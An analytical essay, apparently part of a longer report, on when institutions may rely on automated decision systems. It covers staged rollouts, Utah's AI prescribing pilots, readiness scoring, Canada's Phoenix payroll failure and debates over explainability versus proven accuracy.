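The American standards agency, NIST, recommends much of this in its playbook for managing AI risk. It advises organisations to write and test incident response plans, and to give the people affected a way to contest bad outcomes. NIST is revising the framework the playbook is based on.

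### Shadow running, parallel running and pilots

An institution can gather much of this evidence by introducing a system in stages. Nine hospitals began with shadow running, in which they tried the sepsis model without showing clinicians its scores. The office could use the same method to compare its old and new engines. If they agree on 19,700 of a week's 20,000 claims, officials need to work out only the other 300 by hand, which takes 50 hours. The comparison won't reveal errors that both engines share. Shadow running also can't show how people will react, because they don't receive the new engine's letters.

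In parallel running, staff operate the old and new systems in full and compare the results before the office pays anyone. This tests the forms, the training and the month-end routines as well as the code. It roughly doubles the work, so it is tempting to drop when a project runs short of money.

A pilot uses the new system for real decisions about a limited group. The group should resemble the whole caseload, and the process should be the one the institution will use later, which was not the case with HMRC's child benefit checks. Pilots also tend to get more attention than the system will get later, with the project team on hand to sort out each problem.

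The system then gradually takes on more cases as the evidence improves. For new versions of a model in high-risk services, the UK reference model suggests 5% of cases, then 25%, then all of them, with a switch to turn the model off. If a fault made one decision in a thousand wrong, the housing-benefit office would wrong one person a week at 5%, five at 25% and 20 when the system handled every case. The office could still discover a staffing problem late, because one official could handle the disputes from 5% of claims, but it would need twelve for all of them.

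### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health, a New York company, prescribes acne treatments. The app scans the patient's face, scores the acne, combines the score with a medical history and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), it can choose from only eight medicines, all topical. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is sent. For the next 400 patients, they review every prescription after it is sent, and from then on they check a sample of at least 10%. HealthDay reports that they will draw the sample monthly, but the local radio station KDXU reports in *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* that they will do so weekly.

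Suppose the physicians find no errors at all. The 3/*n* rule then gives these upper bounds:

| Stage | Cases reviewed | Upper bound on error rate | Wrong prescriptions per 1,000 at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 30 |
| Next 400 | 400 | 0.7% | 7 |
| First two stages together | 500 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 10% sample of the next 1,000 | 100 | 3% | 30 |

The third row assumes that the software stays the same throughout. If the company updates it after 500 patients, the evidence for the new version comes from the samples alone, and the app would have to issue 5,000 prescriptions before physicians had checked another 500.

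To move on, the company needs its app to agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A hard stop is a case that the app should pass to a physician because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. The 95% rule allows five disagreements among the first 100 patients. An app with a long-run disagreement rate of 8% has an 18% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 4% has a 21% chance of failing. The company claims a disagreement rate of about 4%, based on over 96% agreement in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

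Whether the rule on hard stops is stricter in practice depends on how many patients should trigger one. If 2% should, the first 100 patients would include about two, and there is a 13% chance that they would include none. Even after 500 patients, a system that had caught all ten hard stops could still miss a quarter of them in the long run.

The app's choice counts as correct if a physician agrees with it. But two physicians can disagree about a cream without either being wrong, and a physician who sees the app's choice first may go along with it. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. This helps with the small numbers, though those cases may differ from those of the patients who download the app.

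For acne creams, these gates are probably adequate. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can message a physician at any time. Utah set stricter requirements for another company, Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. A third company, Doctronic, renews a much wider range of drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, so a good record on asthma drugs doesn't count as evidence about blood pressure drugs.

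Doctronic's pilot also shows the trouble that follows when a review leaves out people who understand the work. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not consulted it. It argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and that, without one, patients may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the reply that the state's licensing division and AI policy office sent the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot but later dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

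### Why readiness scores should not average

Managers often want a single figure for readiness. Suppose a reviewer scores the housing-benefit office 95 for testing, 90 for telemetry, 85 for staff training and 20 for its fallback, because nobody has ever tried running the office without the engine. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is

(95 + 90 + 85 + 20) / 4 = 72.5

If the pass mark is 65, the office can launch without a working fallback. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root, which gives a low score more influence:

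(95 × 90 × 85 × 20)^(1/4) = 61.7

This time the office narrowly fails. If someone writes a fallback plan that nobody rehearses, and the reviewer raises the score from 20 to 30, the geometric mean becomes 68.3 and the office passes. Only a blocking rule would then stop the launch, such as one that no system goes live if any essential item scores below 60. Using the lowest score as the overall score, as *The ML Test Score* does, has the same effect.

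Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index, published in July 2026, uses a geometric mean to score an AI agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of its context (such as instructions and limits on tools), its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. An agent needs 65 to be releasable with caveats and 85 to be fully ready. A serious defect, such as a prohibited use or missing mandatory evidence, blocks release by capping the final score at 64. The software also reports the score before the cap, so a team with a blocked agent can see whether the agent is improving.

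To validate the index, Bousetouane tested 12 agents, one for each combination of three models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and two contexts (weak and strong). Each agent was scored on 25 exchanges designed to provoke mistakes, then passed or failed on ten different ones. Eight of the 12 agents failed. The AUC was 0.98, so a passing agent almost always had a higher score than a failing one.

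The one exception shows how averaging can hide a low score. A healthcare agent built on the weakest model scored 52 for behaviour and at least 92 for everything else. Its geometric mean was 80 and no block applied, so it could be released with caveats. It failed the second test, while a finance agent with the same overall score passed.

The published scores also undermine the case for the full index. Every passing agent scored at least 96 for behaviour and every failing agent scored about 52 or less, so the behaviour score alone separates them perfectly. Yet Bousetouane reports an AUC of only 0.80 for that score. He also credits the blocking rule with a small improvement, although every blocked agent's score was already below the cap. The second test measured behaviour again, so it couldn't show whether an organisation with a high control score could stop its agent. Bousetouane is affiliated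 with ProofAgent.ai, and the tests used the ProofAgent software that calculates the index.

In a larger set of 10,000 exchanges, the strongest model failed 49% of the time with weak context and less than 1% of the time with strong context. The weakest model's failure rate fell only from 98% to 52%. The exchanges were deliberately hostile, so these aren't rates to expect in ordinary use, but they suggest that how an organisation sets up an agent can matter as much as the choice between two competent models. Strong context combined several improvements, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

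### When the institution is what isn't ready

*Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) assigns a system a stage, such as "internal validation" or "limited pilot", instead of a score. Legara, Jose and Martinez work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre and based their framework on two anonymised projects in a large national school system. It has five dimensions: whether the system fits the institution's approvals and daily work, whether it can get the data, whether qualified people can oversee the outputs, whether there is money after the pilot, and whether the legal questions have been answered. A gap in one of these may block the system, limit it to a pilot, or only need watching.

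One project estimated young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs to identify those who might need a health referral. The team had an early model within two months of starting. Getting approval and access to collect data at other schools took over six months more, partly because the school calendar limited when anyone could take photographs. The system has since reached about a dozen schools. To go further, it needs more varied data, people to whom schools can refer the children it identifies, and a legal basis for sharing information about their health.

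The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud, to find those at risk of falling behind. The team had started on a different project but abandoned it because the data it needed didn't exist. Internal reviewers would not allow a wider launch without limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, and protection against stigmatising labels. They also asked how the project would survive a change of leadership. A more accurate model might have helped with the comparison, but it would not have met the other conditions.

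Legara and colleagues present both as working models that stalled for institutional reasons. This is convincing for the reading project, but less so for the photographs. If the data came from too few kinds of school, nobody yet knew whether the model worked for children in other kinds, which is a technical gap as well as an institutional one. The researchers also drew the framework from the same two cases they use to illustrate it, so the cases can't serve as a test of it. The researchers say that independent teams in other countries and sectors need to try it first.

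A stalled project is not always a failure, because launching a screening tool when nobody can help the children it flags would worry their families for nothing.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government launched the Phoenix payroll system in 2016 for about 290,000 employees. The Auditor General of Canada investigated it in *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) and *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) and called it an "incomprehensible failure" of project management and oversight.

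The project was meant to replace a 40-year-old system and save about C$70 million a year, much of it by cutting staff. The government eliminated about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs in 46 departments and set up a pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with about 550 employees. Each employee there would have to do the work of more than two former advisers, which was possible only if the software worked well.

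In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge at Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, did not ask for more money. They removed or postponed some functions to fit the budget, including the processing of retroactive pay. They also did not fully test the system, and they cancelled a pilot with one department that would have shown whether it was ready.

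The executives knew before the launch that Phoenix couldn't perform some critical pay functions, had serious security weaknesses and had no contingency plan. Departments had warned that neither they nor the system was ready. But the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, depended on the same executives for information and got no independent report that the launch should wait. Most of the experienced pay advisers had already gone, so the government had also lost the people who could have run a manual fallback.

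The system launched in two stages, going live in February 2016 for 34 departments with about 120,000 employees and in April for the other 67 departments. The eight weeks between stages included only about four fortnightly pay days, and according to the Auditor General, the department took about four months to recognise that the problems were serious. The second stage therefore began before anyone had learned much from the first. Starting with 5% of employees and waiting for a few months of correct pay would have been slower, but it would have initially exposed some 14,500 people to the faults instead of 120,000.

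By June 2017, the government had yet to process pay requests from about 150,000 employees. Underpayments and overpayments together came to more than C$520 million. Some public servants went for long periods with little or no pay. Overpaid employees had to return money they might already have spent or paid tax on.

A readiness review with the power to block Phoenix could have found several grounds for doing so with existing techniques. But the executives who would have received its results already had most of the information, so the review would have helped only if someone independent had carried it out and reported to the deputy minister or above.

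### What governments now require before launch

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system in realistic conditions before using it, and assess its likely impact. They must also monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight with a way to fail safely, and give those affected a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these requirements.

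An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. Limited pilots are also exempt under certain conditions. This exemption makes experiments easier, but wrongly refusing a person's claim does them as much harm in a pilot as in full use.

The Australian government's technical standard is more specific about operations. Agencies must inject faults, test whether people can control the system, plan for disruptions, introduce the system in phases, carry out readiness checks and define how they will handle incidents. The standard recommends, but does not require, defining when the system should raise an alert and having a way to return to the last stable version. An agency could therefore comply even if an injected fault triggers no alert and it cannot undo a release.

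Both sets of rules are clearer about handling a single appeal or incident than about finding everyone a fault has already affected. They also apply only to AI, so they would not have covered Phoenix, which was conventional payroll software. Like the EU's AI Act, they may not cover the housing-benefit office's rules engine either. An office may have to apply the rules voluntarily to get its most important system ready.

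### The risk of box-ticking

People who have taken part in such reviews often object that they turn into paperwork. A team fills in the form, a committee that wants to launch approves it, and everyone feels safer than they should. This has happened in organisations far more careful than a benefit office. NASA completed a flight readiness review before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer had advised against flying in such cold weather. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about their advice.

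A checklist can be designed to make bad news harder to hide, though it can't force anyone to report it. The UK reference model gives the lowest of its four marks to the answer "We have tested this." To get the highest, a team has to say what the testing showed, which control deals with it, who owns that control and when they will revise it. An outside reviewer can also choose on the day which fault to inject or which fallback to rehearse, so the team can't prepare just one demonstration.

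An institution can test its reviewers as well, by planting gaps in the paperwork and procedures before a review, such as a disconnected emergency number or a listed owner who has left. If the reviewers find only two of ten planted gaps, their approval is weak evidence that a system is ready. The institution can also count how many reviews delay a launch. If 40 reviews in a row approved a launch, and the fallback later failed in eight of those systems, the reviews are not examining fallbacks properly.

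Reviews also take time, and delay can do harm. While the school system waited for approvals, it was not identifying children who might have needed help. The amount of review should depend on what is at stake and how easily the institution can reverse a mistake. A tool that sorts incoming post might need an afternoon's review, while a new rules engine for 20,000 awards a week would justify several weeks of rehearsals. When only part of the evidence is ready, the office can often start by using the engine for claims it could still decide by hand if the engine failed.

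## Whether these should be conditions of reliance

Rehearsals cost money, and until they end claimants have to live with the old system's mistakes. An institution might reasonably ask why it should have to go further than passing tests before it relies on new software. The case for requiring observability, explainability and operational readiness is this:

1. An institution may rely on a decision system only if it can find and correct the system's wrong decisions in tolerable time.
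2. Tests before launch do not find every fault that causes wrong decisions.
3. So the institution has to find some wrong decisions while the system is in use.
4. Finding and correcting them takes a recoverable account of what happened, a reason that someone can check, and people ready to act.
5. Therefore observability, explainability and operational readiness are all conditions of reliance.

Few people would dispute premise 2, since even a program proved correct can receive the wrong rent figure as input. The serious disagreements are about premises 1 and 4.

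Premise 1 can't require an institution to find every wrong decision, because no institution does. A more reasonable reading is that someone should have a realistic chance to notice and correct any fault before it has continued for long. How long is tolerable depends on how fast the harm grows and whether money can undo it. If the housing-benefit office leaves out a £25 weekly supplement for two weeks, it can pay the claimant the missing £50. After six months it owes her £650, and she may have lost her flat.

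Someone could reject premise 1 and hold that a procedure is fair if it gives the right result often enough, even if nobody finds the mistakes. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) links this view to the philosopher John Rawls and illustrates it with the criminal trial. But courts hear appeals, so even this example includes a way to find mistakes. An institution that can't find its wrong decisions also doesn't know how often it gets the right result.

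### The double-standard objection

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold software to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, and then sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason. The paper cites research showing that pretrial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors. Appeal courts also rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

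People normally explain each other's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires. Someone can understand that Mary stayed at home to save for a house without knowing anything about her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of software at a similar level, such as how much each factor counted or what would have changed the result. They support a right to an explanation but object to proposals like one from a House of Lords committee in 2018, which would have kept some AI out of use until it could fully explain its decisions. Young (2022) describes work by psychologists who suspect that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

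Much of this is right, but it doesn't refute premise 1, which applies to people too. Zerilli and colleagues themselves say the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who decides. An office that decides every claim by hand should also be able to find its mistakes, through case notes, supervisors and appeals. But software sometimes needs stronger safeguards than a human official does, for several reasons.

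One reason to require stronger safeguards for software than for human officials is scale. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court also affects millions of people, and that a bigger impact only means higher stakes. By that reasoning, though, a program that decides 20,000 claims a week needs stronger safeguards than an official who decides 200.

Software also repeats a mistake in every case it affects. Suppose 100 officials share the 20,000 claims, and each handles about one claim a week in which the rent changes midweek. If five officials misread the rule, they make about five wrong awards a week. Two officials given the same claim would disagree about one time in ten, which would show that one of them is wrong. A rules engine that applies the same misreading gets all 100 claims wrong, and there is no disagreement to reveal the error. Officials can also share a mistake, as Michigan's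 investigators did when they followed the same decision trees as the software.

Hill adds in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people are opaque in familiar ways that change slowly, whereas opaque AI systems differ widely, change fast and may discriminate in ways nobody has learned to look for. Hill argues that if new kinds of people appeared as quickly and were as unpredictable, we shouldn't trust them with decisions either. This is a good reply for neural networks, but it doesn't apply to a rules engine that anyone can read.

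Finally, a claimant can question an official and mention a back payment, and the official can reconsider the claim on the spot. The official may misremember why she refused it, but once she gives a reason, her colleagues can hold her to it in the next case. A separate tool that explains a model's score doesn't constrain how the model scores the next case. Zerilli and colleagues also argue that people need the threat of punishment only because they have motives to behave badly, which machines lack. But the institutions that run the machines have such motives, as the Post Office did when it defended Horizon.

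The belief-level explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend may be enough for a claimant, but they can be too shallow for the people who have to repair a fault. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. One could say that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down, but engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people can inspect and change software more easily than a brain, and are therefore more responsible for how it works.

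### When proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine, which challenges premise 4. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because patients got better. But treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

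London adds that a doctor's judgement about an unusual patient can be as opaque as a neural network. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because staff can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. London would have regulators treat a model much like a drug and limit it to uses where studies have shown it works. Hospitals would compare it with existing care in trials and keep checking it as clinical practice changes.

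Buijsman replies that patients depend on the final decision, which may be worse than the model's advice. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with a model that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed. In another, recruiters with an 85% accurate model put in less effort and did worse than recruiters with a 75% accurate one.

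The usual explanations haven't solved this problem. Buijsman reports that showing people attributions or counterfactuals made little or no difference to their results, though a few studies found that explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did help. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes favours using an opaque system if it gives better final results despite these difficulties.

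The institution therefore has to know that its results are better. Outcome data can establish this if:

- the right answer arrives soon enough to act on, for the people the system passed over as well as those it picked out;
- someone establishes that answer without relying on the system's output;
- the figures cover the decisions staff actually made with the current version of the model;
- there are enough cases to reveal a fault that affects only a small group.

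Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions, because most missed cancers show up later, as symptoms or at the next screening. Sepsis is harder, since clinicians disagree about who has it and treatment changes what happens next. Lending and hiring usually fail the first condition, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

Even accurate predictions can be dangerous when used for the wrong decision. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have endangered them. London would restrict the model to the use that researchers tested. This is sensible, but the hospital couldn't have discovered the danger from the outcome data alone, because the patients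 with asthma did well in those data.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Good outcome data can replace a reason for each output, but not observability or readiness. The hospital still needs records that link each output to a version of the model and to what later happened to the patient, and staff who will withdraw the model if results get worse. Outcome data also describe a group, so they don't show whether one person's result is right. A patient who doubts her result can have another test, but a claimant who doubts a refusal needs the reason for it.

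### Checking a procedure without seeing the code

An institution may fear that premise 4 would force it to publish its code. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing code is often neither necessary nor enough to show that a process is fair. Most people can't read code, and the code for a machine learning system may reveal only how developers trained it. Even someone who understands the published code can't tell from it whether the institution used that code in her case.

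They propose that institutions prove "procedural regularity" instead, meaning that they announced a set of rules and applied it consistently in every case. Suppose the housing-benefit office wants to keep its risk model secret. Before the week's claims arrive, it publishes a commitment:

*c* = *H*(model, *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, as in the chain of decision records, and *r* is a long random number that prevents guessing. The commitment reveals nothing useful about the model, but the office can't later substitute a different model that matches it. The office makes a similar commitment to each claimant's data.

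The office can then supply a zero-knowledge proof with each score. The proof lets anyone check that the committed model gives that score for the committed data, but reveals neither the model nor the data. If a court later orders the office to hand over the model and *r*, the court's expert can recalculate *c* and confirm that the office used that model.

The same approach works for random checks. If the office tells a claimant that it selected her at random, she can't tell whether an official singled her out. Publishing the code wouldn't help, because an ordinary random draw gives a different result each time. But the office could commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a number drawn later in public. An auditor who learned the secret number could then repeat the selection exactly.

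Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule a good one. An office that applied the wrong savings limit to everyone could supply a valid proof with every refusal. Robodebt could have done the same, because it averaged incomes as its designers intended. A claimant still needs a reason that she can compare with the law. The methods can be inefficient for some software, and they work best if engineers design the system for them from the start. If claimants trust an auditor, the office may find it simpler to show the auditor everything.

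### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Critics of the EU's AI Act often complain about the burden of compliance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent delay to its deadlines only postponed the problem. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* predicts that governments would pay more at first for open-source sentencing software, because they would in effect be buying it instead of renting it. It suggests charitable funding could offset the cost.

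The cost per decision depends heavily on how many decisions the software makes. If the housing-benefit office spends £300,000 a year on audits, records and rehearsals, that is about 29p for each of its million or so decisions. An employer that spends a tenth as much and screens 500 job applicants a year pays £60 for each. It would make sense for the supplier to do the shared part of this work once for all its customers. If that is still too expensive, a manager can read the 500 applications instead of using the software.

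*Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency. Publication can expose personal data, help people game the system and take away a company's competitive edge, and it may achieve little if the model is opaque. These are reasonable objections to publishing everything, but they are much weaker when only an auditor or a court sees the material. An auditor can also learn a lot about an opaque model by running it on altered cases.

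Gaming is a problem when an institution is choosing whom to check. Kroll and colleagues point out that tax cheats could avoid showing the signs of evasion a tax authority looks for if they knew what those signs were. How much this matters depends on what a person loses by changing a sign. A fraudster loses nothing by hiding a house move, but if he declares more income to match his payroll records, he loses benefit, which is what the office wants. But the rules that set the amount of an award are public law, and claimants are supposed to know them. The office can therefore keep the weights in its risk model secret and still explain every award in full.

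### False assurance and delay

Safeguards can also make people trust a system too much. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* warns that people who treat the output of an explanation tool as the model's reasons may form false expectations and rely on it too heavily. Training can have a similar effect. Buijsman describes a 2023 study of consultants who used GPT-4, now an old model, on business problems that it handled badly. Those without training did 16% worse than unaided colleagues, and those who took a short course on using it did 29% worse. The course would still have counted as progress on a readiness checklist that only recorded whether staff were trained. Institutions should therefore have to show that staff catch planted errors, not just that they attended a course.

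Keeping the old process while waiting for better safeguards is riskier than it appears. London points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often outperform clinicians, who overestimate their own ability.

Suppose the housing-benefit office's old process gets 3% of decisions wrong, or 600 a week, and a new system would get 1% wrong, or 200. Delaying the new system for six weeks of rehearsals would then lead to 2,400 extra wrong decisions. But the new system might also have a fault that would affect another 10% of decisions for a year before anyone found it, causing 104,000 wrong decisions. The rehearsals are worth the delay if they reduce the chance of such a fault by more than 2.3 percentage points. After MiDAS and Robodebt, it would be hard to be sure that the chance is below 2.3%.

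Waiting another six weeks would result in another 2,400 wrong decisions and probably remove much less risk. The calculation also depends on the old process's error rate, which the office can learn only by auditing its own past decisions.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have breast cancer. An opaque model misses 60 cancers and a readable one misses 90. The readable model would be better only if radiologists who could follow its reasoning caught more than 30 of the cancers it missed. That seems doubtful, since in the apartment-pricing experiments, people who could see a model's formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

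The programme can therefore relax the explainability requirement for the model if it designs the rest of the process carefully. Buijsman describes a Swedish study in which one radiologist and one AI system examined each woman's images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. A woman had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. The new arrangement saved work and detected more cancers. A doctor could explain the final diagnosis from the further tests, whatever the AI's reasons. The programme would still need to keep the scores and version numbers, trace cancers that appeared later, and recall women if a version proved faulty.

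A health insurer that Buijsman discusses uses a similar division of work. Its software pays claims that score highly enough, and employees decide the rest without AI help. An opaque model can then approve a claim but never refuse one, and few people ask for the reasons behind an approval.

The second hard case is a simple rule applied to millions of people. The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* suggests that some explanation may be enough when a simple algorithm makes an important decision. It reserves heavier requirements, such as error analysis or proof of procedural regularity, for complex algorithms. Robodebt is a strong counterexample, because its calculation, dividing annual income by 26, was easy to understand and still produced incorrect debts.

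Suppose a government applies a savings limit to three million people, and out-of-date records lead to the wrong result for 0.1% of them, or 3,000 people. The government doesn't need detailed telemetry about the program's internal values, because anyone with the inputs and the right version of the program can recalculate them. It has no good reason to omit an explanation, because a simple rule takes almost no effort to explain. It can't relax the requirement for operational readiness at all, because if each correction takes an official two hours, the 3,000 cases will take 6,000 hours, or more than three years' work for one person.

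In an emergency, there may be no time to review a decision before acting on it. Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rank its calls. A caller could die while the dispatcher reads an explanation, so the service can do without explanations at that moment, though investigators will still need them afterwards.

If a caller dies because of a wrong ranking, nobody can correct the decision. Taken literally, premise 1 would forbid both the software and human dispatchers. A more sensible requirement for irreversible decisions is that the service can stop a fault before it harms many more people. That makes observability and readiness more important. If a fault wrongly downgrades one call in 200, it affects five callers a day. A service that checks each morning for patients who were much sicker than their ranking might find the fault within a few days, but if the service waits a month for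 complaints, the fault will have affected 150 callers. Dispatchers also need a fallback they can use immediately, such as a fixed list of symptoms that always get an ambulance.

Sometimes an emergency leaves no time to prepare the system itself. After a flood, a council might have three days to get money to 5,000 households, which is too short for a full readiness review. It can still record every decision and choose to risk mistakes it can reverse over those it can't. For example, it could immediately pay a small sum on every plausible claim and leave refusals until officials can check them. The council should also set a date by which the system must pass a full review or stop. Otherwise it could still be relying on unreviewed software years after the flood.
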